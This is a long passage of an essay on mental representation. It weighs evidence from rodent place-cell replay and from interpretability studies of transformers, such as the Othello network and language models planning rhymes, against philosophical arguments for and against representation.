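In 1971 John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found cells in the rat's hippocampus, a structure important for memory, that each fire mainly when the rat is in one part of its surroundings. Neuroscientists call these *place cells*, and they call the area where a cell fires its *place field*. Different cells have fields in different spots, so a large group covers a room. O'Keefe and Lynn Nadel proposed in 1978 that the cells form a *cognitive map*, reviving an idea the psychologist Edward Tolman had used in the 1940s to explain how rats find their way through mazes.

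A place cell that fires when the rat enters its field might be doing no more than the governor's arms do, but place cells also fire when the rat is somewhere else. While a rat pauses or sleeps, they often fire in quick succession, in the order the rat would cross their fields on some route. This is called *replay*, because the earliest examples repeated routes the animal had already taken. It usually accompanies a *sharp-wave ripple*, a brief burst of fast electrical activity in the hippocampus. *Is there a pilot in the brain?* also mentions "preplay", in which cells fire in the order of places the animal has not yet visited.

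To find the route in such a burst, researchers first measure how often each cell fires at each location while the rat is running around. They then cut the burst into very short windows and calculate which location best fits the spikes in each one. Suppose cell 1 fires at the rate f₁(x) when the rat is at place x, and produces n₁ spikes in a window of τ seconds, and likewise for the other cells. If the cells fire independently and every place is equally likely beforehand, the probability of place x is proportional to:

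f₁(x)<sup>n₁</sup> × f₂(x)<sup>n₂</sup> × … × e<sup>−τ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)</sup>

The powers are large for places where the active cells usually fire. The last factor is small for places where the cells as a group should have been firing a lot.

In an example with invented numbers, cell 1 fires 20 times a second at the north well and once a second at the south well, and cell 2 does the reverse. In a 20-millisecond window, cell 1 fires once and cell 2 stays silent. The last factor is the same for both wells because the rates add up to 21 at each, so the north well is 20 times as likely as the south well, a probability of about 95%. In the next window, the most likely place might be slightly further south, and the estimates from a series of windows form a path.

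### Planning the way home

Pfeiffer and Foster (2013), in *Hippocampal place cell sequences depict future paths to remembered goals*, used this method on four rats in an arena two metres square with 36 small wells in its floor. In each trial, a rat first had to find liquid chocolate in a well chosen at random. It could then get more at a "home" well, which stayed the same all day and moved on the second day. For the first 19 trials of each day, no random well was used twice, so every trip home started from a different place. The rats reached the home well sooner and by shorter paths than the random wells, so they evidently remembered where home was and could not detect the chocolate from a distance.

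Electrodes recorded between 103 and 250 cells at once. Pfeiffer and Foster looked for bursts of firing while the rat stood still, and kept those in which the calculated positions formed a sufficiently long and smooth path. They found 2,028 over the eight sessions. These bursts lasted about a tenth of a second on average and covered between 40 centimetres and two metres. Shuffling the cells or their place fields rarely produced such paths, and each of the 2,028 had at most a 2% probability of arising by chance.

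Most of the paths started from where the rat was. When it was away from home, they ended at the home well much more often than anywhere else in the arena, and after the home well moved, their endpoints moved too. Time spent at the well doesn't explain this, because the paths did not favour other places where the rats had spent even longer. Past reward doesn't explain it either, because the random well that had just supplied chocolate was only weakly represented when the rat was at home.

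The paths also resembled the route the rat was about to take more than the route it had just taken. This held for the first 19 trials, when the rat had never made that trip before. It also held when the rat went somewhere other than home, and home then featured less in the firing. The paths matched the rat's future route better than its current heading, so the result wasn't simply due to the way the rat was facing.

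A rat starting from a new well can't be replaying a trip it has made. Its brain has to combine where it is now with where the chocolate was earlier. This makes the task a much better example of a representation-hungry problem than the macaques' fights. But the match between firing and movement is a correlation. The arena was also an easy test of planning because it had no barriers, and Pfeiffer and Foster left open whether the sequences could follow a route around them. John Widloski and Foster reported in 2022 that the sequences do, and that they change when the barriers move.

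Other evidence limits how much of the rat's navigation such planning can explain. In 2021, Anna Gillespie and colleagues found that replay in a maze with several arms reflected past goals and places the rat had not visited recently, not the arm it chose next. *Execution of new trajectories toward a stable goal without a functional hippocampus* reports that animals can take new routes to a goal that stays in the same place even when the hippocampus is not working. That is compatible with the 2013 result, because Pfeiffer and Foster moved the home well every day to make the task depend on the hippocampus. Pfeiffer and Foster also cite work in which disrupting ripples in waking animals harmed working memory but spared longer-term reference memory. The sequences may therefore matter mainly when the goal is new.

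A newer study, *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, examined the three seconds before animals left a starting well. In most earlier tasks the goal was fixed or each goal had its own route, so it was hard to separate a signal about the destination from one about the path. The study found that the sequences before departure differed according to where the animal was about to go. It also links the goal to activity in the prefrontal cortex and the thalamus, which raises the possibility that other regions determine the destination and the hippocampus only reflects it. Testing whether firing in the hippocampus affects what an animal does requires changing that firing.

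### Licking in the wrong place

Robinson, Descamps and colleagues (2020) did this in mice in *Targeted Activation of Hippocampal Place Cells Drives Memory-Guided Spatial Behavior*. Each mouse, with its head held still, ran on a wheel to move along a two-metre virtual track. To get sugar water, it had to spend three seconds in a zone about 160 to 179 centimetres along the track and lick at least three times. More than ten licks outside the zone ended the trial. The cells they studied contained one protein that glowed when the cells were active and another that made them fire when hit by a laser.

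The researchers imaged about 600 cells per session, of which about 140 had place fields on the track. They stimulated the cells with fields in the reward zone for about a second whenever the mouse passed the 105-centimetre mark. On average, only about 15 of these cells responded. Across 12 sessions with eight mice, the mice nevertheless licked more at that point than they had before. Stimulating a larger number of cells without place fields did not increase licking, so general excitation of the hippocampus was not the cause.

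The extra licking alone is weak evidence that the cells stand for a place, because cells that are normally active just before a mouse licks might only trigger licking. The results for cells with fields near the start of the track are harder to explain this way. After the researchers stimulated those cells at the same mark, mice spent more time beyond the reward zone. In the sessions where overshooting increased, they also licked less in the zone on the trials when they ran past it. Robinson and colleagues suggest that the stimulation made the mouse underestimate how far it had come, and so run too far.

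These effects were modest, and the start-cell result comes from only seven mice. The experiment also activated cells for one stretch of track at a time, not sequences for a whole route. It shows that place cells influence what a mouse does, but not that the sequences Pfeiffer and Foster recorded guide a rat home. To test that, researchers would have to replace one planned sequence with another and see whether the rat took the substituted route.

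### A firing pin and a map

Even if the sequences do guide the rat, we still have to explain what the cells do that makes them representations and not just causes. This is Ramsey's job description challenge. He presses it hardest against *receptors*, which are states that scientists call representations because they respond reliably to some condition. He compares them to the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, which sets off the cartridge, so the pin responds reliably to the trigger and makes the gun behave appropriately. But we learn nothing more about the gun by saying that the pin represents the trigger.

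A traveller can use a map to work out which turning comes after the bridge, because the marks on the map are arranged in the same way as the places they stand for. The groove in Ramsey's toy car stands for a bend in the same way, but nobody has to read it, because the car itself steers by the groove instead of the bend.

A place cell that fires as the rat crosses its field fits the description of a receptor. The same cell has a different role when it fires in a sequence before the rat sets off. Nothing at the home well is acting on the cell then, and what matters is which cells fire before and after it. If the rat's brain uses that order to choose a direction, the sequence functions as a map. Nobody has yet demonstrated that the sequence guides the rat's movements, whereas anyone can see the rudder running along the groove.

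Philosophers call a state of this kind a *structural representation*: the relations among its parts mirror relations among the things it represents. In the hippocampus, the relevant relation is timing. Cells with neighbouring fields tend to fire closer together in time than cells with distant fields, even during rest. The cells' positions in the brain don't matter, because the hippocampus, unlike the map in the frog's brain, does not place cells with neighbouring fields side by side.

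Mirroring is easy to find, however. Someone could pair 36 chess pieces in a box with the 36 wells of the arena and contrive a relation among the pieces that matches the distances among the wells. As with Searle's wall, the match comes entirely from the person who sets up the pairing. Facchin also wonders whether mirroring differs from tracking. Place cells show why someone might doubt that it does, since the same cells track the rat's position as it runs and take part in the mirrored structure when it stops.

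### Two accounts of content

Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) adds the conditions that the chess pieces do not meet. He starts from a *task function*, his term for an outcome that a system produces reliably in varied circumstances and that a process such as natural selection or learning from rewards has stabilised. He then asks how the system produces that outcome. If its inner states correlate with the world or correspond to it in structure, and the system succeeds because it uses those relations, then the relations determine what the states represent. No process in the rat's brain responds to relations among chess pieces in a box, so the pieces represent nothing for the rat.

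Shea uses place cells as one of his examples. The rats reached home from many different wells, and learning from the chocolate stabilised this ability. If the order of firing helps the rats get home because it matches the layout of the arena, a sequence represents a route. If someone had silently put a glass wall across the route, the sequence would misrepresent it. The licking mouse would be another case of misrepresentation. Its cells for the reward zone fired when it was half a metre short of the zone, and this mismatch explains why its licks brought no reward.

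Real errors are harder to interpret. *Hippocampal place cell sequences differ during correct and error trials* reports that as rats learned where a reward was, the sequences extended further ahead of them along the path. The sequences grew similarly on trials when the rat went wrong, although they differed in other respects. A rat can evidently have a sequence running ahead of it and still make a mistake, and we can't tell from the growth alone whether the sequence was false or the rat failed to follow it.

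"Place" may also not be the right description of what the cells represent. Ormond and O'Keefe (2022), in *Hippocampal place cells have goal-oriented vector fields during navigation*, recorded rats in a maze of small platforms and found that the cells' firing depended strongly on direction. Each cell's preferred directions pointed towards a particular spot. These spots clustered near the goal and shifted towards its new location when it moved. *A flexible hippocampal population code for experience relative to reward* describes mice on a virtual track with a hidden reward zone that the experimenters moved from day to day, and reports hippocampal activity organised around the reward.

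This is like the dispute over whether the frog's signal means "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". Robinson and colleagues' track had the same ambiguity, because the reward was always in the same place. They estimate that, on average, only one or two of the cells they activated were likely to code for reward alone. But the rodent case is easier to investigate than the frog's, because researchers can move the reward without changing the room and see whether a cell's firing follows the reward or the room. If some cells follow the room and others the reward, then on Shea's account they can have different contents.

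Frances Egan gives content a smaller role. In her view, a computational theory describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes. Saying that the mechanism's states are about wells or walls adds a *gloss*, an informal commentary that connects the mathematics with the task we want to understand. For the rat, the theory might describe the hippocampus as finding a path through a set of linked states. In the gloss, those states are places in the arena and the path leads to chocolate.

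Robinson and colleagues note that hippocampal cells also fire in sequences along dimensions other than space. This fits Egan's view well, since the same kind of computation may need a different gloss in each task. On her view, the stimulated mouse's circuits may have computed exactly what they always compute, and the error appears only when we describe their states as being about the track.

Shea and Egan can agree about every spike and still disagree about whether the match between firing and places helps explain the rat's success or is part of how we describe it, so recordings will not settle the dispute. Shea's view is better for explaining why the rat reached the chocolate, since a path through the same linked states would have been useless in an arena with a different layout. Egan's mathematical description is enough to explain how one burst of firing leads to the next. But even if talk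 of places is only a gloss on the firing, it has to fit the evidence, and "the home well" fits the ends of the sequences while "the well that last gave chocolate" does not.

### Absence is not enough

Some anti-representationalists think the idea of representation-hungry problems is mistaken. Degenaar and Myin, in *Representation-hunger reconsidered*, imagine a woman who has to walk around a sideboard in her hall. After someone takes the sideboard away, she still walks the same curve in the dark out of habit. They argue that if she didn't need to represent the sideboard while it was there, removing it can't have created a representation in her head, because she is doing exactly what she did before.

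Degenaar and Myin extend the argument to imagination. Many psychologists think that picturing a face reuses processes involved in seeing one, and people imagining an object tend to make small eye movements like those they make when looking at it. If seeing works without representations, then partly repeating it may too. They treat the second kind of representation-hungry problem similarly. A hand, a puff of air and a magnet can all move the same piece of iron, but the iron's movement doesn't represent what the three causes have in common. Likewise, they argue, a common inner effect of many different inputs isn't a representation unless some further theory explains why it is one.

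They anticipate the reply that planning a trip to an absent place is by definition a representational activity, so whatever goes on inside the planner must be representational too. This reply confuses what needs explaining with what explains it. The activity is about the absent place, but its causes need not be, just as whatever makes a person tall need not be tall. The philosopher Farid Zahnoun makes the same complaint, and suspects that the argument is appealing because of an old assumption that causes resemble their effects.

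This is right as far as it goes, and it counts against anyone who infers from "the rat is planning a route home" that its brain must contain a state about home. The rodent evidence does not depend on that inference. Pfeiffer and Foster found a detailed correspondence between firing and places, and the recordings could have turned out otherwise. The sequences might have ended at the wells where rats spent most time, or matched only the routes they had already run. Degenaar and Myin object to a notion of representation that no finding in neuroscience could count for or against, but findings can count for or against the notion used here.

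Degenaar and Myin's sideboard example does not fit the rat's case either. The woman repeats a movement she has made many times, while the rat takes a route it has never taken, after brain activity at rest that differs from its activity while running. They could answer that a brain might recombine old responses into a new one without representing anything. It might, but they would then need to explain why recombining the responses in the order of the places gets the rat to the chocolate, and a structural representation is one explanation. They say they are neutral about any reason for positing representations that doesn't depend on absence or abstractness. The place-cell evidence supplies such a reason, so they can accept most of it without giving up their argument.

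### Finding the cathedral without a map

In his 2026 preprint, Facchin reads Clark and Toribio differently. He agrees that they never claimed representations were necessary, but he thinks their empirical challenge rests on a false assumption that when the thing an agent is concerned with is absent or abstract, the agent's surroundings as a whole don't supply the missing information either.

His main example is a traveller, Benedetta, who lands at Malpensa airport on her first visit to Milan and wants to see the cathedral, which is far out of sight. She has no mental map of the city. She gets there by following signs to the train, reading the map in the metro station and counting three stops, or by asking people. Animals also use their surroundings in this way. Many species of wasp leave a chemical mark where they have been, so they don't have to remember it. Robots with no memory have solved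 mazes that require a choice at a junction by using their position relative to the wall to preserve the information about which way to turn.

For the abstract kind of problem, Facchin cites a neural network that Paul Gorman and Terrence Sejnowski trained in 1988 to tell mines from rocks by their sonar echoes. No single feature of the echo gives the answer. Philosophers usually look for a network's representations in its hidden layer, the units between input and output, but a version without one still did quite well. A signal that seems unruly can therefore contain more usable information than one might expect. The versions with a hidden layer did better, however, so the hidden units were still useful.

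Facchin is persuasive about how much the environment provides, but Benedetta's signs help her only because she is going to the cathedral. The signs to the toilets are just as visible, and nothing in the airport determines which she should follow. He replies that how she selects a sign is a question about the mechanism in her head, which his argument does not concern. He also sets aside cases such as dreaming, where the surroundings contribute almost nothing, as exceptions to a general rule.

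His second argument is that the definition covers too much. Supporters of representation usually say that seeing is a problem of the abstract kind, because a round image on the retina could come from a small ball nearby or a larger one further off. They also say that signals from a moving limb reach the brain too late to control it, which makes the limb absent in the relevant sense. If so, avoiding an obstacle is representation-hungry too, yet Clark and Toribio had already granted that simple robots do this without representations. This is a real problem for the definition, because a class that includes nearly all seeing and moving can't distinguish planning from walking. It does not affect the evidence from rats, which doesn't depend on the definition.

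Facchin makes no claim about what is in the rat's head, so he can accept everything in the rodent studies, but he also gives no alternative explanation of the sequences. He does insist that those who posit representations bear the burden of proof and should first rule out simpler explanations by association. The simplest of these is that the rat has learned a separate route from each well. It fails in Pfeiffer and Foster's arena because the starting wells were new.

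A better explanation is that the rat has learned which way to go from each spot, so that it heads home from anywhere in the arena, as a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl. If so, we would expect directions to converge near the goal, as Ormond and O'Keefe found. This explanation would also fit van Gelder's account, since the home well would be an attractor. *Predictive Place-Cell Sequences for Goal-Finding Emerge from Goal Memory* describes a related computer model that uses attractor dynamics to produce sequences towards a goal without storing individual routes.

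But the model also needs a memory of the goal, and its attractors lie in a network whose states correspond to places. It therefore explains how a structural representation could produce a new route, but does not remove the need for that representation. The attractor bowl alone could explain why a rat runs home from a well it has never started from, but not why the cells for places along its route fire in order before it moves, or why cells for a different set of places fire when it is about to go somewhere else.

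## Two trained networks: an Othello board and a planned rhyme

Robinson and colleagues could activate some of a mouse's place cells, but they could not replace one planned route with another. Artificial neural networks are far easier to experiment on because researchers can record every unit, change any of them partway through a computation, and rerun the same input to see what difference the change made. They have done this with a small network that learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello, and with language models in which a rhyme word becomes active before the model writes the line that will end with it.

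### Reading activations and changing them

These networks are *transformers*, the design behind most current language models. A transformer passes a sequence of words or other symbols through a series of layers. At each position in the sequence, every layer updates a long list of numbers, called activations, and the final list determines the prediction of the next symbol. The Othello network has eight layers and 512 unlabeled numbers at each position.

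Probes, like those Tang and colleagues used for objects in boxes, show what information a network's activations contain. To find out whether a layer distinguishes singular subjects from plural ones, researchers run thousands of sentences through the network, record the layer's activations, and label each recording "singular" or "plural". They then train the probe to predict the label from the activations, and test it on new sentences. The simplest kind, a *linear* probe, multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and outputs "plural" if the total is high enough. A more complicated probe can detect information encoded in more complicated ways, but it may also compute the answer itself from other information in the activations.

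Even a very accurate probe shows only a correlation. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to change some activations partway through, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare the output with the original. Some of these interventions, called *ablations*, remove information, while others swap one value for another.

Machine-learning researchers often call any pattern of activations a "representation", regardless of its function. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for patterns whose function is to carry content. They also note that researchers use "feature", the field's preferred term, sometimes for a pattern inside the network and sometimes for a property of the input, which fails to distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content.

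Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns the stricter sense into three tests of whether activations represent a property:

1. The activations carry information about the property, as a successful probe would show.
2. Later layers use that information to do the task, so that removing it, and changing nothing else, makes the output worse.
3. The activations can be wrong about the property. When they are, later layers treat the input as having a property that it lacks.

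Harding imagines a language model that judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it mistook "waltzes" for a verb. To support that explanation, a researcher would have to find a state that distinguishes nouns from verbs, show that the model's judgements depend on it, and show that it marked "waltzes" as a verb in this sentence. If switching the state to "noun" made the model accept the sentence, the explanation would be very convincing.

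The second test is hard to run. The activations that distinguish singular from plural may also carry the structure of the sentence, so an imprecise edit could spoil the output by damaging that structure. Nobody knows in advance how the later layers use the information. Harding proposes an edit that makes the property undetectable to every successful probe that might plausibly use the activations as the later layers do. She suggests that such probes should usually be linear and no larger than necessary.

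Some philosophers would set a weaker standard. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) connects probes with theories on which to represent something is to carry information about it, so a good probe is already strong evidence of representation. But these theories have always had trouble explaining how a representation can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops Harding's third test and argues that her tests show only that a network represents something *for a particular task*. This restriction matters because a state that helped with many tasks would explain much more than a state that helped with one.

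### A board that nobody supplied

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A move is legal only if the new disc traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so a disc placed as white may change colour several times over the next ten moves. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that the legality of a move depends on the arrangement of discs across the whole board, not on any simple feature of the previous move.

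Kenneth Li and colleagues described the Othello network in 2023. They trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves, with each game written as a list of the squares where the players had put their discs. They didn't give it the rules or show it a board. After training, the moves it predicted were legal more than 99% of the time.

It might have done this by picking up statistical patterns in the lists, or by keeping track of the board. To find out, Li and colleagues trained probes to say whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Probes with an extra layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, according to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025).

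*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the analogy of a bird that calls out legal moves while two people play Othello. The players then find two sorts of seeds beside the bird, laid out in a grid that matches their game. They would probably conclude that the bird was using the seeds to keep track. A good way to check would be to move a seed and listen to the next call.

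Li and colleagues did the equivalent by changing the activations until the probe's reading of one square changed, then letting the later layers run. The network's predictions shifted to moves that were legal on the edited board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could have produced, which is hard to explain if the network was relying on its memory of similar lists.

The more complicated probes might still have been computing part of the board state themselves instead of reading it from the network. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that linear probes had failed because of how the discs were labelled. The network encodes each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), not as black or white. The table uses invented numbers to show why this makes a linear probe for colour fail.

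| Player to move | Disc on the square | Label | Number in the network's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | black | mine | +1 |
| Black | white | yours | −1 |
| White | black | yours | −1 |
| White | white | mine | +1 |

A black disc produces +1 on half the turns and −1 on the other half, and so does a white one, so no fixed weight on this number can separate the colours. A probe for "mine" (the player to move) and "yours" (the opponent) needs only the sign. Probes with these labels were right more than 99% of the time from the end of the fourth layer onwards, and pushing the activations along the directions the probes had found changed the predicted moves.

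This network does well on Harding's tests. Its activations carry information about the board, and later layers use that information. When researchers edit the activations, the network makes moves that are legal on the edited board but illegal in the actual game, as one would expect if the activations misrepresented the game. The network also makes smaller errors without any editing.

In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) extended the first test by training seven language models on Othello. They report that all seven learned the layout of the board, with very similar features, and call this considerably stronger evidence than the earlier studies gave. It is stronger evidence that the result does not depend on one network, but it does not show that any of the seven uses these features.

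Brooks had no hope that representations would arise by themselves in connectionist networks. One did in the Othello network, and the network's moves depended on it before anyone had worked out the code. Brooks could fairly answer that this shows a board code is useful, not that it is necessary. He could add that such a code suits a game with 64 squares and strict turns much better than it suits an office full of people.

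### Many small rules

A person who plays Othello without a board can apply one rule everywhere, which is to find the trapped lines and turn them over, but the network seems to work differently. In 2024, Jennifer Lin and colleagues traced one of its neurons and found that it responds when a player has just moved to square A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The neuron then pushes the network's code for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". This rule does not apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned a large collection of such rules.

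The A4 rule is also unreliable because it checks whether B4 and C4 are occupied but not who owns them. As a result, the network's activations sometimes encode the wrong owner of a square for a few layers before later layers correct the error. These errors occur without any editing by researchers.

Singh and colleagues automated the search for local rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to predict the neuron's activity. In the fifth layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 neurons well. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

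They also tested single patterns by switching off the neurons for a particular line, such as a diagonal, that made a move legal. Across 48 squares away from the centre, this cut the probability of the move to less than 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions. When a different line made the same move legal, switching off the same neurons did this in only 0.76% of positions. The tenfold difference shows that the neurons do what their trees describe. But the move nearly always kept more than 1% of its original probability, so other mechanisms must also contribute. Singh and colleagues mention one, a set of circuits that carry changes of ownership forward from move to move and do not follow local rules.

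The local-rules account is fairly compatible with the claim that the network represents the board, though people sometimes present them as rivals. The rules are about squares, and typically require that one square is empty, the next is "yours" and the one after that is "mine". Singh and colleagues' trees also worked about as well when they used the probes' readings of the network's own code instead of the true position. The neurons that pick out legal moves therefore appear to draw on a shared code for the squares, which earlier layers have built. That code would still represent the board even if many local, imperfect rules kept it up to date.

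The local-rules account does rule out a general procedure for the game. The network apparently has many separate rules for what counts as a trapped line instead of a single one, which would help explain why it is not perfect. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) found in *From States to Dynamics* that the probability it gives to illegal moves rises during a game and reaches about 7% by move 58. They also trained linear probes that distinguish legal moves from illegal ones, and the different ways of breaking the rules from each other. They did not edit the activations, so they showed that the activations contain information about the rules but not that the network uses it.

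### Good predictions without a general model

In 2024, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested whether networks that predict well have learned how their subject works. They compared the network trained on random games with another trained on championship games, in a study that Cao and colleagues summarise. The championship network sometimes predicted a move after one opening and rejected it after another, although both led to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal moves, most of the resulting games were invalid. The network trained on random games did not have these problems. Championship players avoid most legal positions, so training only on their games is less likely to teach a network anything that covers the rest.

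In a newer test, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a trained network a new task. As they describe in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they assigned every Othello board a 0 or a 1 at random, trained the network further on a small number of labelled games, and looked at its answers for other games. If the network works from the board, it should give the same answer for different move sequences that lead to the same board. Its answers for different boards should not consistently match.

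A transformer that had learned Othello before starting a new task scored 0.70 for treating the same board alike, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A transformer with no Othello training scored 0.71. For telling different boards apart, the Othello-trained transformer scored 0.62 and the other scored 0.84. Other kinds of network improved on the first measure after Othello training, but all of them did worse on the second.

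When Vafa and colleagues trained a network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but had "enough of" it right to give the same legal moves as the real board. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. The researchers found something similar with a network trained on simulated orbits. It predicted the positions of planets almost perfectly, but when they trained it further to predict the forces, its answers fitted a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each sample of solar systems.

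A network can fail these tests even if a probe can read nearly every square of its board, because the two methods measure different things. The probe gets many labelled examples and shows that the board can be recovered from the activations. Vafa and colleagues gave the network only a few examples and measured whether it relied on the board when nothing forced it to. A network could encode the board accurately but pass that information to little besides the neurons for legal moves. That would justify Harding's caution about tying each representation to a task. It would also make the Othello board much less useful to the network than a chart is to a navigator, who can use the same chart to plan a voyage, report a wreck or settle an argument.

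The Othello case also reopens the question of what a network's internal states are about. The network is never shown a board and was trained only to predict moves. A sceptic can say that its states summarise a list of moves and that "board" is our word for the summary, just as Egan calls "home well" a gloss on the mathematics of the rat's hippocampus. The summary does preserve who owns individual squares, including many that make no difference to the next move, so it contains more than which moves are legal. But every fact about the board follows from the list of moves, so no experiment on this network could distinguish a state about the board from a state about what the list implies.

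### A rhyme chosen before the line

The Othello network's input does not include the board, only the moves that determine it. A word that a language model has not yet written is absent in a stronger sense. In the 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude language models, looked for representations of such words inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended "had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending with "starving rabbit".

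Lindsey and colleagues found that patterns of activation for "rabbit" and "habit" were already present at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. A language model produces one word at a time, so it could instead have written most of the second line without regard to the rhyme and then chosen a final word that fitted. When the researchers suppressed the pattern for "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they added a pattern for "green", it wrote a line that ended in "green", which does not rhyme. The earlier words changed too, so that the line led up to the new ending.

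A July 2026 follow-up by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, includes a similar experiment on a newer model. After the line "The soldier marched into the night", the model normally wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight", and the word "fight" was already active at the start of the second line. When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the activations, the line ended with "morning light".

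The change from "coming" to "morning" is the most important part of the result because it shows that the state affected more than the final word. "Morning" fits well before "light" but poorly before "fight", so the change makes sense only in view of the ending. The state therefore stood in for a word the model had not yet written and guided the model towards it. A sceptic could compare a mere tendency to say "fight" to the tickle before a sneeze, which reliably leads to a sneeze without representing one, but such a tendency would not explain the change to "morning". Other words have their own states, which can be exchanged for the state for "fight", so it belongs to a scheme and meets all of Haugeland's conditions.

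Harding's third test needs some adjustment here, because a plan is not true or false. If the model had planned "fight" and then written "war", we would say that it had abandoned the plan, not that the plan had been mistaken. A shopping list similarly stands for things that are not yet in the basket, and when the two differ, the mistake is usually in what the shopper picked up.

The planned rhyme is harder for Brooks to dismiss than the Othello board. The state behind it arose in training, concerns something absent, and has effects that don't depend on an observer. Brooks could reply that a language model's input and output are all words, so its planned word is the same kind of thing as they are, whereas an animal's route is very different from the firing of its cells. That difference limits what the result implies about animals, but the model's state is still a representation.

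### States that a model can put into words

Gurnee and colleagues found the planned rhyme with a method they call the *Jacobian lens*. It starts from a simple question: if we nudge the activations in one layer slightly, how much more or less likely does the model become to say a particular word, now or later? In a single text, the answer depends heavily on what the text is about. The researchers therefore averaged the effect over a thousand texts, which leaves the activations' general tendency to bring up each word. In a simplified form, the calculation is:

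word scores = W × J × h

- h is the list of activations at one position in one layer.
- J is a table of numbers that gives the average effect of a small change in h on the activations in the final layer, at that position and later ones.
- W is the table the model already uses to turn its final activations into a score for every word.

The highest-scoring words form a short list of what the layer's activations prepare the model to mention. Each word has a direction in the activations, and the researchers can exchange two words by swapping the amounts along their directions while leaving the rest of the activations unchanged.

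The method selects directions by their effect on words, so editing them predictably changes the model's output. Gurnee and colleagues accept this, so their better experiments involve words that never appear in the output. One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Harding's third test applies here without adjustment, because the edited state misrepresents which animal spins webs, and the model gives a wrong answer that fits the error.

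They tried this on 50 such prompts, and the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the numbers, by about 17% of its depth. This is evidence against the possible objection that the direction for "ant" already contains a little of the number 6, because in that case both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

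Unlike the Othello board, some of these states serve many tasks. The researchers replaced the model's state for "France" with its state for "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model answered each for China. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled its strength. Countries worked best and numbers worst. Gurnee and colleagues compare the set of such states to the brain's *global workspace*, the broadcasting system in Shanahan and Baars's account of relevance, because one state can supply many computations. Global workspace theory holds that people are conscious of whatever this system broadcasts. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) discuss the comparison at length in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, and their questions led to some of the later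 experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the model experiences anything, and they do not claim that it has the structure that the theory attributes to the brain. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate specialised processors, and information passes through its layers in one direction instead of looping back. The lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, which may be why it did badly with numbers, and its results are unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. The states it finds account for no more than a tenth of the variation in the activations. Most of the study concerns Anthropic's own models, whose internals outsiders cannot inspect, although Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model.

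After removal of the most active of these states at each position, the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely on questions like the one about the spider. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its working than when it had to answer at once. The written steps seem to partly replace the internal states, much as signs and metro maps did for Facchin's traveller in Milan.

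One experiment gives the sceptic some support. The researchers showed the model a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations. The model answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, and could still detect an inserted French sentence. The lens showed "Spanish" about equally often in all these tasks.

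Some other state must therefore keep the model writing in Spanish. A researcher who had only the lens reading would naturally but wrongly assume that the state it picked out was guiding the writing. For that task, the state is a representation only in the eye of the observer, as Brooks said, and researchers could learn this only by changing the state. Even where the state does affect the output, McDowell could accept every result and still say that the state carries content only "as if". Whether the model itself believes that the passage is in Spanish is a separate question.

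## When any algorithm can be read into a network

Interventions on a network's activations are much better evidence than a probe. But the usual intervention test for whether a network runs a particular algorithm is flawed, because even networks that cannot do the task can pass it.

### Swapping one step of a calculation

The usual test relies on *causal abstraction*. Researchers write the algorithm as a set of variables, match each variable to some part of the network's activations, and check whether changing that part affects the network in the same way that changing the variable affects the algorithm.

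In a task that the psychologist David Premack used in 1983, an animal or person sees two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does, and "no" otherwise. An obvious algorithm decides whether the first pair matches, decides whether the second pair matches, and compares the two verdicts. To find out whether a network has a variable for the first verdict, a researcher can:

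1. run it on two squares followed by a circle and a star, for which the right answer is "no";
2. run it on another input, whose first pair does not match, and record the activations that supposedly carry the first verdict;
3. run the original input again, with the recorded activations in place of its own.

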